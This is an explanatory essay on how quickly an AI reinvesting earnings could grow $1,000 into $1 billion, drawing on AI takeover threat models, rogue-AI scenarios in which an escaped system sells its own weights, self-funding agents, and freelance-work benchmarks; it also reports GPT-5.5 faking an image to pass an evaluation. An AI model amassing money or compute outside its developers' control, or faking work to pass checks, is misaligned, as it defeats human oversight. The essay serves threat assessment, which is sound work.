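# How long it would take an AI to turn thousands of dollars into billions by reinvesting its earnings

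## What multiplying money a million-fold requires

Researchers who study AI takeover, in which AI systems take control of the world from humans, often suppose that a system acting against its developers' wishes would need money. It would have to pay for the computers it runs on, and it might also need to hire people or buy equipment. In some scenarios, the system starts with a few thousand dollars and reinvests its earnings until it has billions. People would have far more chance to notice and respond if this growth took several decades than if it took a month.

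In the simplest case, an AI starts with $1,000 and has to reach $1 billion by reinvesting what it earns. How fast the money must grow is a matter of arithmetic, whatever the AI sells.

### Where the question comes from

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems with roughly human abilities, each able to do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Such systems could earn money, use it to buy or rent more hardware, and run more copies of themselves, which would earn money in turn.

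*Compute* is the processing power an AI runs on, whether rented or owned. An *agent copy* is one running instance of an AI system, with its own tasks and compute. The *stake* is the money the AI has available to invest at a given moment. A *cycle* is the time between spending a dollar and being able to spend the revenue it produced.

Karnofsky's AIs start with a lot of computing power. On the figures he uses, the computers that trained the first human-level system could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He doesn't estimate how quickly the copies could make money, which he finds "hard to say", though he thinks they could quite possibly amass huge resources fast. An AI with $1,000 would reinvest its earnings in the same way but start with far less, so the lack of an estimate matters even more.

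*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that keep themselves running without human participation. The paper counts an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost, which consists of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that only just meets this condition can keep running, but its money doesn't grow. Growing $1,000 a million-fold requires a surplus at every stage along the way. Qu and colleagues see only limited evidence that agents can even keep themselves running for long in realistic conditions.

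Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers the cost of compute the only intrinsic limit on how far such agents can copy themselves. He expects competition among agents to push pay for online gig work down to subsistence level, and says he is unsure how profitable an independent agent would be. The real examples so far are tiny. In September 2026, an agent "about 12 days old" emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for freelance work to cover its token budget, the bill for the text it reads and writes. Bronsdon (2026) followed up on that email in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*.

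### Counting in doublings

Money compounds when each period's earnings are added to the sum invested in the next. If $1,000 grows 10% a month, it gains $100 in the first month and $110 in the second, because the second month's 10% applies to $1,100. After a year it has grown to $3,138, compared with $2,200 without compounding.

The handiest measure of such growth is the *doubling time*, the time the stake takes to double. Ten doublings turn $1,000 into $1,024,000, and ten more turn that into about $1.05 billion, so the AI needs slightly fewer than 20. A logarithm gives the exact count. The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log₂, is the number of times one must multiply by 2 to reach it: log₂(8) is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Pocket calculators usually lack a key for base-2 logarithms, but dividing one base-10 logarithm by another gives the same result:

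log₂(1,000,000) = log₁₀(1,000,000) ÷ log₁₀(2) = 6 ÷ 0.30103 = 19.9

For any other pair of sums, the number of doublings is log₂(final sum ÷ starting sum), and the total time is that number multiplied by the doubling time. If growth is given as a rate r per period, the doubling time is log(2) ÷ log(1 + r) periods. At 20% a year, money doubles in 3.8 years.

The time needed depends on what a quoted growth rate refers to. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagine an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's money, and conclude that with a "2x higher yearly growth rate" the employee would catch up in 13 years. This is right if the employee's money doubles relative to the fund's every year, since log₂(10,000) is 13.3. But a reader who signs as Hoagy considered a case where the employee earns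 10% a year and the fund 5%, and got 189 years. (The exact figure is 198, because the employee's money grows relative to the fund's by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.05 each year, a gain of slightly less than 5%.) Both readings fit the phrase, but the resulting times differ by a factor of about 15.

### The growth that each deadline demands

Growing $1,000 into $1 billion takes about 19.9 doublings, so dividing each deadline by 19.9 gives the average doubling time an AI would need to meet it.

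| Time allowed | Doubling time | Growth required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.4 days | 64% a day |
| 3 months | 4.6 days | 16% a day |
| 1 year | 18 days | 3.2 times a month |
| 3 years | 55 days | 100 times a year |
| 10 years | 6 months | 4 times a year |
| 76 years | 3.8 years | 20% a year |

The bottom row is roughly the record of one of the most successful investors alive. Berkshire Hathaway, the company Warren Buffett took over in 1965, has gained 19.7% a year on average since then and more than 6,099,294% in all, according to MarketBeat. That total percentage gain is about a 61,000-fold increase, enough to turn $1,000 into about $61 million, and it took 16 doublings over some sixty years. Growth has also slowed, since Fortune put the average over the first fifty years at 21.6%.

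Even the ten-year row requires growth far beyond what ordinary investment returns. An AI could reach it only by running something like a young business, where a dollar of spending can bring back much more than $1.20 within weeks. The length of the cycle then matters as much as the profit. If revenue takes a week to come back, an AI trying to multiply its money a million-fold in four weeks has only four cycles, and must multiply its stake by 32 in each. If revenue comes back in a day, it has 28 cycles and needs to grow its stake by only 64% in each. How much an AI can grow its stake per cycle depends on its profit margin and how much of the profit it reinvests.

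The time needed depends much more on the doubling time than on the exact starting and final amounts. An AI that starts with $5,000 instead of $1,000 still needs 17.6 doublings to reach $1 billion, and on the one-year schedule it saves about six weeks. Raising the target to $10 billion adds 3.3 doublings, or two months. Even from the $8 that Bronsdon paid, reaching $1 billion takes only 27 doublings. But someone who takes the doubling time to be 18 days when it is really 36 will be wrong by a year.

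Getting from $1,000 to $1 million takes 10 doublings, half the number needed to reach $1 billion, although $1 million is only a thousandth of the goal. At a steady rate on the one-year schedule, the AI would have $1 million after six months and would look like a modest online business. It would reach $500 million only 18 days before the end.

A steady rate is a strong assumption, especially in the second half, because a method that turns $1,000 into $2,000 may not work with $100 million. If the doubling time lengthens from 18 days to 36 once the stake passes $1 million, the second half takes a year and the whole process takes 18 months.

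### Wealth, revenue and valuation

People often confuse three quantities when they make claims about fast growth. *Wealth* is the value of what an owner has, minus debts. *Revenue* is what customers pay over some period, before any costs. A *valuation* is the price investors put on a whole company, which reflects the profits they expect in future years. The stake is the part of an AI's wealth that it can spend now, so a billion dollars of revenue or valuation may come with a much smaller stake.

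Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Matthew Gallagher opened it in September 2024 after spending $20,000 on software and a first month of marketing, and used AI tools for the code, the advertisements and much of the customer service. A New York Times profile, which also ran as The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026), called Medvi a $1.8 billion company, using its projected sales for 2026. In 2025, its sales were $401 million and its profit was $65 million. Total profit by the time of the article was $70 million to $80 million, and the company had no official valuation.

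The $1.8 billion is 16.5 doublings of the initial $20,000, and the accumulated profit is about 12. Over the 19 months between the opening and the article, that works out to a doubling every 35 days for the headline figure and every 48 days for the profit. If those rates continued, a million-fold increase would take a little under two years based on the headline figure and more than two and a half based on the profit.

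Profit is the better measure, but it still overstates what $20,000 and some software can do unaided, because partner firms supplied the doctors, pharmacies and shipping, and Gallagher ran the business himself. The growth may also depend on methods that cannot last. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* lists a warning letter from the US drug regulator over misleading marketing, a class action over spam, and thousands of advertisements, many of them under the names of doctors who do not appear to exist. Gallagher blames an affiliate for the conduct behind the letter. Still, the Times checked the revenue and profit against the company's financial records, and 12 doublings in 19 months is very fast. That pace falls between the one-year and three-year rows of the table, though it covers only a little over half of the doublings needed to multiply money a million-fold.

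A company's valuation exceeds its money in hand by more than its revenue does. Fortune (2026) lists the valuations of the largest technology companies alongside their latest annual results. The row for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, combines figures from Quartz (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

| Company | Valuation | Revenue in a year | Profit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
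| Nvidia | over $5 trillion | $215.9 billion | $120.1 billion |
| Alphabet | $4.55 trillion | $403 billion | $132 billion |
| Apple | $4.49 trillion | $416 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $10 billion | loss of almost $42 billion |

Investors value the three profitable companies at roughly 35 to 42 times a year's profit. Switching from profit to valuation as the measure therefore adds more than five doublings, a quarter of those needed to turn $1,000 into $1 billion, without any extra earnings. Anthropic is a more extreme case, valued at close to a trillion dollars after a year of heavy net losses (which can include accounting charges as well as cash spent). Investors also put $65 billion into the company in a single round in May 2026. An AI that relies on reinvested earnings gets no money from investors, so the growth of companies that do is a poor guide to how fast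 its stake could grow.

Anthropic's *run rate* of $47 billion, disclosed in May 2026, is not directly comparable to its revenue of $10 billion the year before. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so the $47 billion reflects one strong period, while the $10 billion is the total for a year that included its weakest months. Comparing the two makes it look as if revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year. A fair comparison would use two run rates or two full-year totals.

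An AI might also have something valuable besides money. Xu and Shulman argue that an escaped AI's main asset would be its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In their example, a system costs $1 trillion to train, and a rival of its developer would pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for a copy. The upper figure looks too high, because their assumptions yield a maximum of $750 billion: a monopoly on the system is worth one to three times its training cost, competition halves the available profits, and the rival gets 10% to 50% of the market. Another commenter, Ben Pace, adds that two competitors can often cut profits by much more than half. The weights add nothing to the AI's stake until a buyer pays, but even the low figure is fifty times the billion-dollar target, so a single sale at that price would make all 20 doublings unnecessary.

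## Turning margins, reinvestment and time into a growth rate

An AI without something that valuable to sell has to fund all 20 doublings from its earnings. How long each doubling takes depends on how much revenue each dollar of spending brings in, how soon that revenue arrives, and how much of the profit is reinvested.

### From one dollar to a doubling time

Suppose an AI spends all of its $1,000 on what it needs to do paid work, and 30 days later has $1,500 in revenue. The length of this cycle, T, is 30 days. The *revenue multiple*, R, is the revenue that each dollar of spending brings in over a cycle, here 1.5.

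The first $1,000 of the revenue only replaces what the AI spent. The other $500 is profit, and for each dollar spent it comes to R − 1, or 50 cents. The AI may not want to risk all of it, so it puts back a fraction b, the *reinvestment share*. If b is 0.8, it adds $400 to the original $1,000 and holds back $100. The next cycle starts with $1,400, which is 1.4 times the old stake. That number is the *growth factor*, G, and in general

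G = 1 + b(R − 1)

At that rate the stake doubles in log 2 ÷ log G cycles of T days each. With natural logarithms, written ln,

doubling time = T × ln 2 ÷ ln G

In the example, doubling the money takes ln 2 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 2.06 cycles, or 62 days. A million-fold increase takes ln 1,000,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 41 cycles, or about 3.4 years.

The formula assumes the AI spends its whole stake at once and gets the return all at once 30 days later, so the money grows in jumps. If the AI spread its spending over the month, the money would grow more smoothly at the same average rate.

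R has to include every cost. Qu and colleagues set a break-even condition for a self-funding agent that corresponds to R = 1. Suppose someone estimates that a dollar of compute brings in $2, but forgets that the agent also spends 30 cents on outside tools and failed attempts. The true R is 2 ÷ 1.3, or 1.54. With 30-day cycles and full reinvestment, a million-fold increase would take 962 days instead of the estimated 598.

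### Margin, turnover and return on capital

Businesses seldom report a revenue multiple. They report a *profit margin*, which is profit as a share of revenue. At a 20% margin, each dollar of revenue costs 80 cents to earn, so each dollar of spending brings in 1 ÷ 0.8 = $1.25. The conversion in general is

R = 1 ÷ (1 − margin)

A 50% margin therefore means R = 2, and a 90% margin means R = 10. R rises faster at higher margins. Increasing the margin from 20% to 25% raises R only from 1.25 to 1.33, but increasing it from 90% to 95% doubles R from 10 to 20.

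A business's growth rate depends on its margin and on how much money it ties up and for how long. *Return on capital* is a period's profit divided by the money tied up to earn it. It equals the margin multiplied by the *turnover*, which is the period's revenue per dollar of capital. NYU Stern's *Margin/ ROIC by Sector (US)* (2026) lists all three figures for 5,994 American companies, using operating profit after tax. The last column below shows how long a company would take to grow a million-fold if it reinvested all its profit once a year and kept earning the same return.

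| Sector | Margin | Yearly revenue per dollar of capital | Return on capital | Million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water utilities | 29.87% | $0.24 | 7.25% | 197 years |
| Grocery and food retail | 1.50% | $4.65 | 6.98% | 205 years |
| Healthcare support services | 2.71% | $11.75 | 31.86% | 50 years |
| Software (system and application) | 32.62% | $1.54 | 50.17% | 34 years |
| Computers and peripherals | 21.59% | $3.62 | 78.17% | 24 years |
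| All non-financial companies | 12.33% | $1.43 | 17.69% | 85 years |

Water utilities keep about twenty times as much of each sales dollar as profit as grocers do, yet the two earn nearly the same return. This is because a grocer sells and replaces its stock many times in the years a utility takes to earn back the cost of its pipes. Healthcare support companies keep less than three cents of each dollar and still earn over four times the utilities' return. Computers and peripherals have the highest return of any sector in the data, but even at that return a million-fold increase takes 24 years.

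An AI could beat these figures with an ordinary margin if it got its money back quickly. With a 20% margin and a one-month cycle, its stake grows by a factor of 1.25 each month, or 14.6 each year, so a million-fold increase takes a little over five years. Software companies have higher margins, but they bring in only $1.54 a year for each dollar of capital, while the AI in this example brings in $1.25 a month.

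### How the total time responds to R, T and b

The next table shows how long a million-fold increase takes under different assumptions. The calculations leave out payment delays, taxes and fixed costs, and hold R constant however large the stake becomes.

| R | Margin | 30-day cycle, all profit reinvested | 3-day cycle, all profit reinvested | 30-day cycle, half the profit reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
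| 1.2 | 17% | 6.2 years | 227 days | 11.9 years |
| 2 | 50% | 598 days | 60 days | 1,022 days |
| 10 | 90% | 180 days | 18 days | 243 days |

Total time is proportional to T, so a cycle one-tenth as long cuts the total to a tenth, whatever the margin. R has a weaker effect, because the time depends on the logarithm of G. With all profit reinvested, G equals R, so halving the total time by raising R alone requires squaring R. At R = 1.2, this means raising R to 1.44, and the margin only has to rise from 17% to 31%. At R = 2, the margin has to rise from 50% to 75%. At R = 10, it has to rise from 90% to 99%, which means cutting the cost of each dollar of revenue from ten cents to one.

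So raising its margin helps an AI a lot when the margin is low, but when the margin is high, getting its money back sooner helps more. With full reinvestment, a 1% shorter cycle saves more time than a 1% higher revenue multiple once R is above 2.72 (*e*, the base of natural logarithms), which is a margin of 63%.

In the physicist Max Tegmark's short story *The Last Invention of Man*, published in Nautilus, a company sets its AI to do small paid tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for piecework. Each dollar spent on cloud computing brings in slightly more than $2, and customers pay after about eight hours. With the earnings reinvested, the money doubles three times a day, which is growth of about 9% an hour. At that rate, $1,000 would become $1 billion in under a week.

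The company also considers making a computer game, which would take a day and $1 million of computing, and bring in $250 million in its first week on sale. The margin is 99.6%, against roughly 50% for the small tasks. But each cycle takes eight days, so the 250-fold return is a growth rate of only 3% an hour. A million-fold increase at that rate would take 20 days. To keep up with money that doubles every eight hours, the game would have to return nearly $17 million for each dollar spent on it. The company still regards games as the more sustainable plan, because in the story the supply of small tasks runs short at about $1 million a day. Tegmark invented these returns, so they are not evidence of what an AI could earn.

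Reinvesting less of the profit slows growth most when margins are thin. Halving b nearly doubles the total time at R = 1.2, but adds only about a third at R = 10, where half the profit is still 4.5 times the money spent. An AI would have reasons not to reinvest everything. The agents that Qu and colleagues describe keep a reserve in their own cryptocurrency wallets to get through failures and uneven income.

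If the target is total wealth, the AI's reserve counts as well as its stake. At R = 2, an AI that reinvests half its profit and saves the other half adds a dollar to its reserve for every dollar it adds to its stake. When the stake reaches $1 billion after 1,022 days, the reserve holds about another billion. The two together pass $1 billion about 51 days earlier. If the AI instead spends the other half, for example on legal advice or hiring people, it has only the stake.

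### The sustainable growth rate of a company

Corporate finance has had a close relative of this formula since 1977, when Robert Higgins asked how fast a company can grow without selling new shares or leaning more heavily on debt. His answer, the *sustainable growth rate*, is in its simplest form

growth rate = share of profit retained × return on equity

*Equity* is the owners' money in the business, and return on equity is profit divided by equity. A company that earns 30% a year on its equity and retains half its profit can grow 15% a year. The same calculation gives the AI's growth factor, G. Its growth in one cycle (G − 1) is the share of profit it retains (b) times the return on its own money over the cycle (R − 1).

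The share of profit a company reinvests can matter more to its growth than the return it earns. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, uses Coca-Cola's 2010 accounts as an example. The company earned 63.87% on its equity, excluding cash, but reinvested only 8.18% of its profit. Multiplying the two gives an expected growth rate of 5.22% a year, which doubles profits in about 14 years. Reinvesting everything at 63.87% would double them in 17 months. Coca-Cola almost certainly couldn't invest that much at that return, which is a good reason for a company to pay out its profits. The growth calculation therefore has to use the return on the next dollar invested, which can be far lower than the average return on past dollars.

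Higgins's formula assumes that the margin, the revenue per dollar of assets, the retained share and the ratio of debt to equity stay fixed. Equity then grows by the retained profit, and debt, assets and sales grow in proportion. The formula also assumes that customers will buy the extra output. People writing about AI often make the same assumption of proportional growth. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, for example, doubling the compute for running models doubles the number of models, which "naively" earn almost twice as much revenue. An AI that reinvests at a constant R relies on this assumption at each of its 20 doublings.

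A company can raise its return on equity by borrowing, but an AI that nobody lends to has only its own money to invest. Return on equity is margin × turnover × (assets ÷ equity), where margin is profit after interest as a share of sales and turnover is sales per dollar of assets. A company with a 10% margin, $1.50 of sales per dollar of assets, and twice as much in assets as in equity earns 30%. An AI with the same margin and turnover but no debt has assets equal to its equity, so it would earn 15%.

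Companies can also grow faster than the formula allows. According to ISED Canada's *Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises Growth Study*, firms that expand faster than they can afford usually have to borrow, issue shares, sell assets or slow down. An AI that rents its computers has no equipment to sell or pledge to a lender, and probably no shareholders, so it would mostly have to slow down. The formula is therefore closer to an upper limit for such an AI than for a company.

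The larger difference is that an AI renting compute uses up its capital. A water utility collects 24 cents a year for each dollar of capital, and seven of those cents are profit. This is a tolerable business because the utility still has its pipes at the end of the year. An AI that spent a dollar on rented compute and got 24 cents back would have lost 76 cents, because it would own nothing when the rental ended. It has to recover everything it spends from customers in each cycle before it makes any profit.

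In exchange, a renter can put its revenue into more computing as soon as the money arrives, while a growing utility has to wait for pipe to be laid. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly once a year. That would be very fast for an economy, but an AI growing at that rate would still need about 20 years to turn $1,000 into $1 billion.

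The usual yearly version of the sustainable growth rate fits an AI badly because the cycle can be so short. *How Fast Can Your Company Afford to Grow?* (Churchill and Mullins, 2001) gives managers a version that fits better. It calculates the growth a company can afford from how long cash stays tied up before customers pay, how much cash each dollar of sales needs, and how much it generates. The first of these corresponds to T. At a 20% margin, a dollar of sales needs 80 cents and generates 20 cents, so the gain per cycle is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%, the same as R − 1 when R is 1.25.

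### Checking a claimed growth rate

Solving the formula for G, the growth factor per cycle, is often the quickest way to test somebody else's estimate. For money to grow a million-fold in D days, G has to be 1,000,000 raised to the power T ÷ D. With a one-year deadline and 30-day cycles, G is 3.1, which requires a 68% margin if all profit is reinvested. Weekly cycles require a 23% margin, and daily cycles 3.7%. A claim that an AI could do it in a year on ordinary margins therefore depends on how quickly customers pay and how quickly the AI can find ways to reinvest the money.

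Medvi, the online seller of weight-loss drugs, had a 16% margin in 2025, or R = 1.19, and its accumulated profit works out to a doubling every 48 days. Both figures can hold only if the money came back about every 12 days, or sooner if the founder took any profit out. Such a short cycle seems possible for a company that buys advertisements, sells online and leaves the pharmacies to its partners. The margin may also have been higher in the early months, in which case the cycle could have been longer.

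The most common mistake in estimates like these is to treat a margin as a growth rate. Treating a 20% margin as 20% growth a year gives 76 years for the million-fold increase, when an AI with monthly cycles would need five. Treating it as 20% growth per cycle is a smaller error, since the correct figure is 25%, but the error grows as margins rise. With a 90% margin, assuming 90% growth per 30-day cycle gives 646 days, when the correct answer is 180.

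A claim of "50% profit" can mean two things. If the profit is half of revenue, R is 2, and with 30-day cycles the million-fold increase takes 598 days. If the profit is half of spending, R is 1.5, and the same increase takes 1,022 days.

Adding returns that should be compounded underestimates growth, and the error becomes very large over long periods. An AI that makes $1,000 of profit on $1,000 every 30 days without reinvesting it would need about 82,000 years to accumulate $1 billion. If it reinvested all its profit, it would need 598 days.

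The *rule of 72*, a popular shortcut for doubling times, errs in the other direction. It divides 72 by the percentage growth per period, and it works well at the rates savers and investors usually see. At 8% a year it gives nine years, which is almost exactly right. At R = 10, where the stake grows by 900% per cycle, it gives a doubling time of 0.08 of a cycle, but the true figure is 0.30. An estimate using the rule would put the million-fold increase at 48 days instead of 180.

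## Estimating what a dollar of compute earns

The calculations so far have taken R, the revenue multiple, as given. For an AI that sells its work and spends its money mainly on compute, R depends on what a job pays, how often clients accept the result, and what each attempt costs.

### Counting the failures

Suppose an agent copy does jobs that pay $100 each. Every attempt uses $10 of compute, and clients accept one attempt in five. Five attempts cost $50 and bring in $100, so R is 2. In general,

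R = price of a job × chance of acceptance ÷ cost of an attempt

Leaving out the four failed attempts would raise R to 10. With 30-day cycles and all profit reinvested, the estimated time for a million-fold increase would then fall from 598 days to 180.

By the same formula, the agent breaks even when its acceptance rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the price, which is 10% here. Below that rate, it loses money in every cycle, however quickly its clients pay.

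### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on freelance projects, is one of the few AI tests that record both what a piece of work is worth and whether a client would accept it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, and added some from elsewhere. They kept 240 projects, each with a brief, the files needed to do the job, and the work a professional delivered. The projects include product animations, floor plans, a web game, audio editing and data dashboards.

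The professionals took 28.9 hours on average. The projects are worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. The paper gives a mean of $632.60 because it leaves out the 5% of projects with no recorded price. A few large projects, the most expensive at $22,500, pull the mean well above the median of $200.

Three human evaluators compare each piece of the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent gets the brief and the files once and cannot ask questions.

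In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 4%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported July 2026 results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These were also the top three on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, that month.

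Some reports give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, and that the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22.

Part of the improvement since 2025 may come from giving agents more time, software and feedback. The first agents typically had an hour per project and little suitable software. In the July runs, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents but still scored only 4%.

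Newer models are probably better at this work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at their research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. On average, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra satisfied 65% of the marking scheme. This score can't be used as the chance that a client would accept the work, because a client may refuse to pay for work that is two-thirds right.

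### From success rates to R

The Center for AI Safety limited spending to $150 per project for Fable 5, which has higher token prices, and $50 for the other two models. With a 15.8% success rate and an average project price of $600, Fable 5 earns about $95 per attempt. If it spends the full $150, R is 0.63.

| Model | Success rate | Spending limit | Expected revenue per attempt | R at the limit | R if every attempt succeeded |
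|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $95 | 0.63 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | 1.0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $38 | 0.75 | 12 |

Opus 4.8 roughly breaks even. Fable 5 completes almost twice as many projects but would lose 37 cents of every dollar. It would need a success rate of 25% to break even at its limit.

But the models probably spent less than these limits, which the Center for AI Safety chose so that most projects would finish without reaching them. Fable 5 makes money if it spends less than $95 an attempt on average. At $75, R would be 1.26. There may also be extra costs, such as renting the graphics chip that agents could use for tasks like rendering video.

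In the 2025 results, agents could spend up to $30 per project, but Mazeika and colleagues put the average cost of an attempt at $2.34. Manus completed projects worth $1,720. If it cost as much as the average agent, its 240 attempts cost about $562 in total and R was 3.1. If it had spent $30 on every attempt, R would have been 0.24. So Manus could have been profitable on these projects even though it failed 97.5% of the time, because each failure cost so little.

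Multiplying the success rate by the average price also assumes that the agent does equally well on cheap and expensive projects. Manus, however, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, because those it completed were worth about $290 each. If Fable 5's successes were also worth about half the average, its R at the spending limit would be 0.30.

The newer models may do better, because success rates in the July results did not fall as the time a human needed went up, and projects that take people longer tend to pay more. If success is unrelated to price, an agent gains by attempting only the expensive projects. The total and the median imply that the more expensive half of the projects are worth at least $1,063 each on average. At that price, Fable 5's R would be at least 1.12 even if it spent $150 on every attempt. Checking whether success is unrelated to price would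 require the success rate by dollar value, but the July results give only the rate by project.

The test also leaves out the work of finding clients. Suppose an agent spends $2 of compute on each proposal and wins one job in ten. Each job it attempts then costs $20 more, which lowers Fable 5's R from 0.63 to 0.56 and Opus 4.8's from 1.0 to 0.71. Real clients also ask questions and request changes. Their feedback could raise the acceptance rate, but each round of revisions uses more compute. Trials in which agents handle real money test these parts of the job better.

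The benchmark's own measure of savings from AI can't replace R, because it ignores the cost of failed attempts. It adds up the lowest cost of completing each project, using the human price if an AI fails, and compares the total with what the professionals charged. An agent that attempts ten $600 projects at $150 each and completes one would show a saving of 7.5%, but it would have spent $1,500 to earn $600, so R would be 0.4.

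### Choosing which jobs to attempt

If Fable 5 could attempt only the projects it was going to complete, every $150 spent would bring in $600, even if the model were no more skilled than before. R would be 4, and with 30-day cycles a million-fold increase would take about 300 days.

Even a rough ability to choose would help a lot. Let p be the share of all projects that the agent can complete, t the share of those that it takes on, and f the share of the other projects that it takes on by mistake. Its success rate on the projects it attempts is then

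pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose Fable 5 takes on 80% of the projects it can complete and 20% of those it can't. With p at 15.8%, its success rate rises to 43% and R to 1.7. Without selection, it would need to be able to complete 2.7 times as many projects to do as well. If assessing each brief costs $5, R is still 1.5. Ignoring that cost, Fable 5 would break even at $150 an attempt if it were only about 1.8 times as likely to take on a project it can complete as one it can't.

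It is uncertain how well agents can do paid work. The time a job takes a person is a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success didn't fall on longer projects. Agents still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

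The type of work is a better guide. In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. On APEX-Agents, which covers tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, it was 30%. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of mostly written office work, evaluators rated the best model's output at least as good as an expert's in 74% of cases. The scores are only loosely comparable because the three tests use different standards. Still, a gap this large suggests that an agent could raise its success rate considerably by choosing a different kind of work.

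Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. An agent that could choose its work might take those projects first, so the benchmark may understate how often it would succeed. But clients can also use AI to do those jobs themselves. According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on freelance platforms, Upwork has acknowledged that AI is hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less.

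The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. When it tried a separate AI judge in place of human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file and looking at the shapes in it.

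If an agent relied on such a judge to decide what to submit, clients would reject at least about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's submissions. Checking finished work also can't recover the compute used to produce it. To raise R, the agent has to turn down bad projects before it starts or abandon them early, and the benchmark doesn't test either ability.

### What it costs to rent a chip

The spending limits above reflect the token prices that developers charge. An AI that controls a copy of its own weights could instead rent chips and run itself, avoiding the developer's profit margin. For example, if half of Fable 5's token price were margin and the AI could run itself as efficiently as its developer does, an attempt would cost $75 instead of $150 and R would double.

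AI usually runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, and a common benchmark for rents is Nvidia's H100. SemiAnalysis, which publishes the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, tracks H100 rents under contract. The typical range fell from $2.70–3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025, then rose to $2.10–2.70 by April 2026, up about 40% at the midpoint. From February 2026, H100s available to rent without a contract were sold out.

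In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. The two figures come from different samples, but an estimate should use what renters pay where possible, since providers may not find renters at the price they advertise.

It is less clear how rents have moved since then. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that GPU rents rose in November, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

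Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices can move differently from rents. The average price of AI models fell 39% between October and November 2026 while GPU rents rose. If the cost of a Fable 5 attempt fell by 39%, its R at the spending limit would rise from 0.63 to 1.04. However, the average is weighted by how many tokens customers buy from each model, so it also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. An estimate of R should use the price of the particular model, or the rent if the AI runs on its own chips.

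### The chip that costs $2 an hour

80,000 Hours imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run, does the work of a human knowledge worker, and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. R is then 10 or 100. With 30-day cycles and all profit reinvested, a million-fold increase would take 180 days if R is 10 and 90 days if R is 100.

The $2 hourly price is a little low for late 2026, but correcting it makes little difference. At $2.74 an hour, the lower R falls from 10 to 7.3 and the time rises from 180 days to 209.

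The earnings are also realistic as human pay. The professionals in the Remote Labor Index made roughly $22 an hour, going by the average price and completion time. Brand and Burnham suggest that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than $600. It is much less certain that a chip could earn as much as these people do. One can estimate its R as

R = hourly pay × hours of human work the chip does in an hour × share of its time spent on paid jobs × chance of acceptance ÷ hourly rent

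If a chip works at human speed, has paid work half the time and gets half of that work accepted, it earns an average of $5 an hour at a rate of $20 an hour. Renting the chip costs $2.74 an hour, so R is about 1.8. At that R, a million-fold increase would take 23 cycles, compared with six at R = 10.

The number of chips per worker could raise or lower the result. A large model may need several chips at once, but the same chips can run many copies. Suppose a model needs eight chips, which rent for $22 an hour at October's prices. If they run one copy that earns $20 an hour, the AI loses money. If they run 40 such copies, each copy costs 55 cents an hour and R is 36, provided the AI can find work for all of them.

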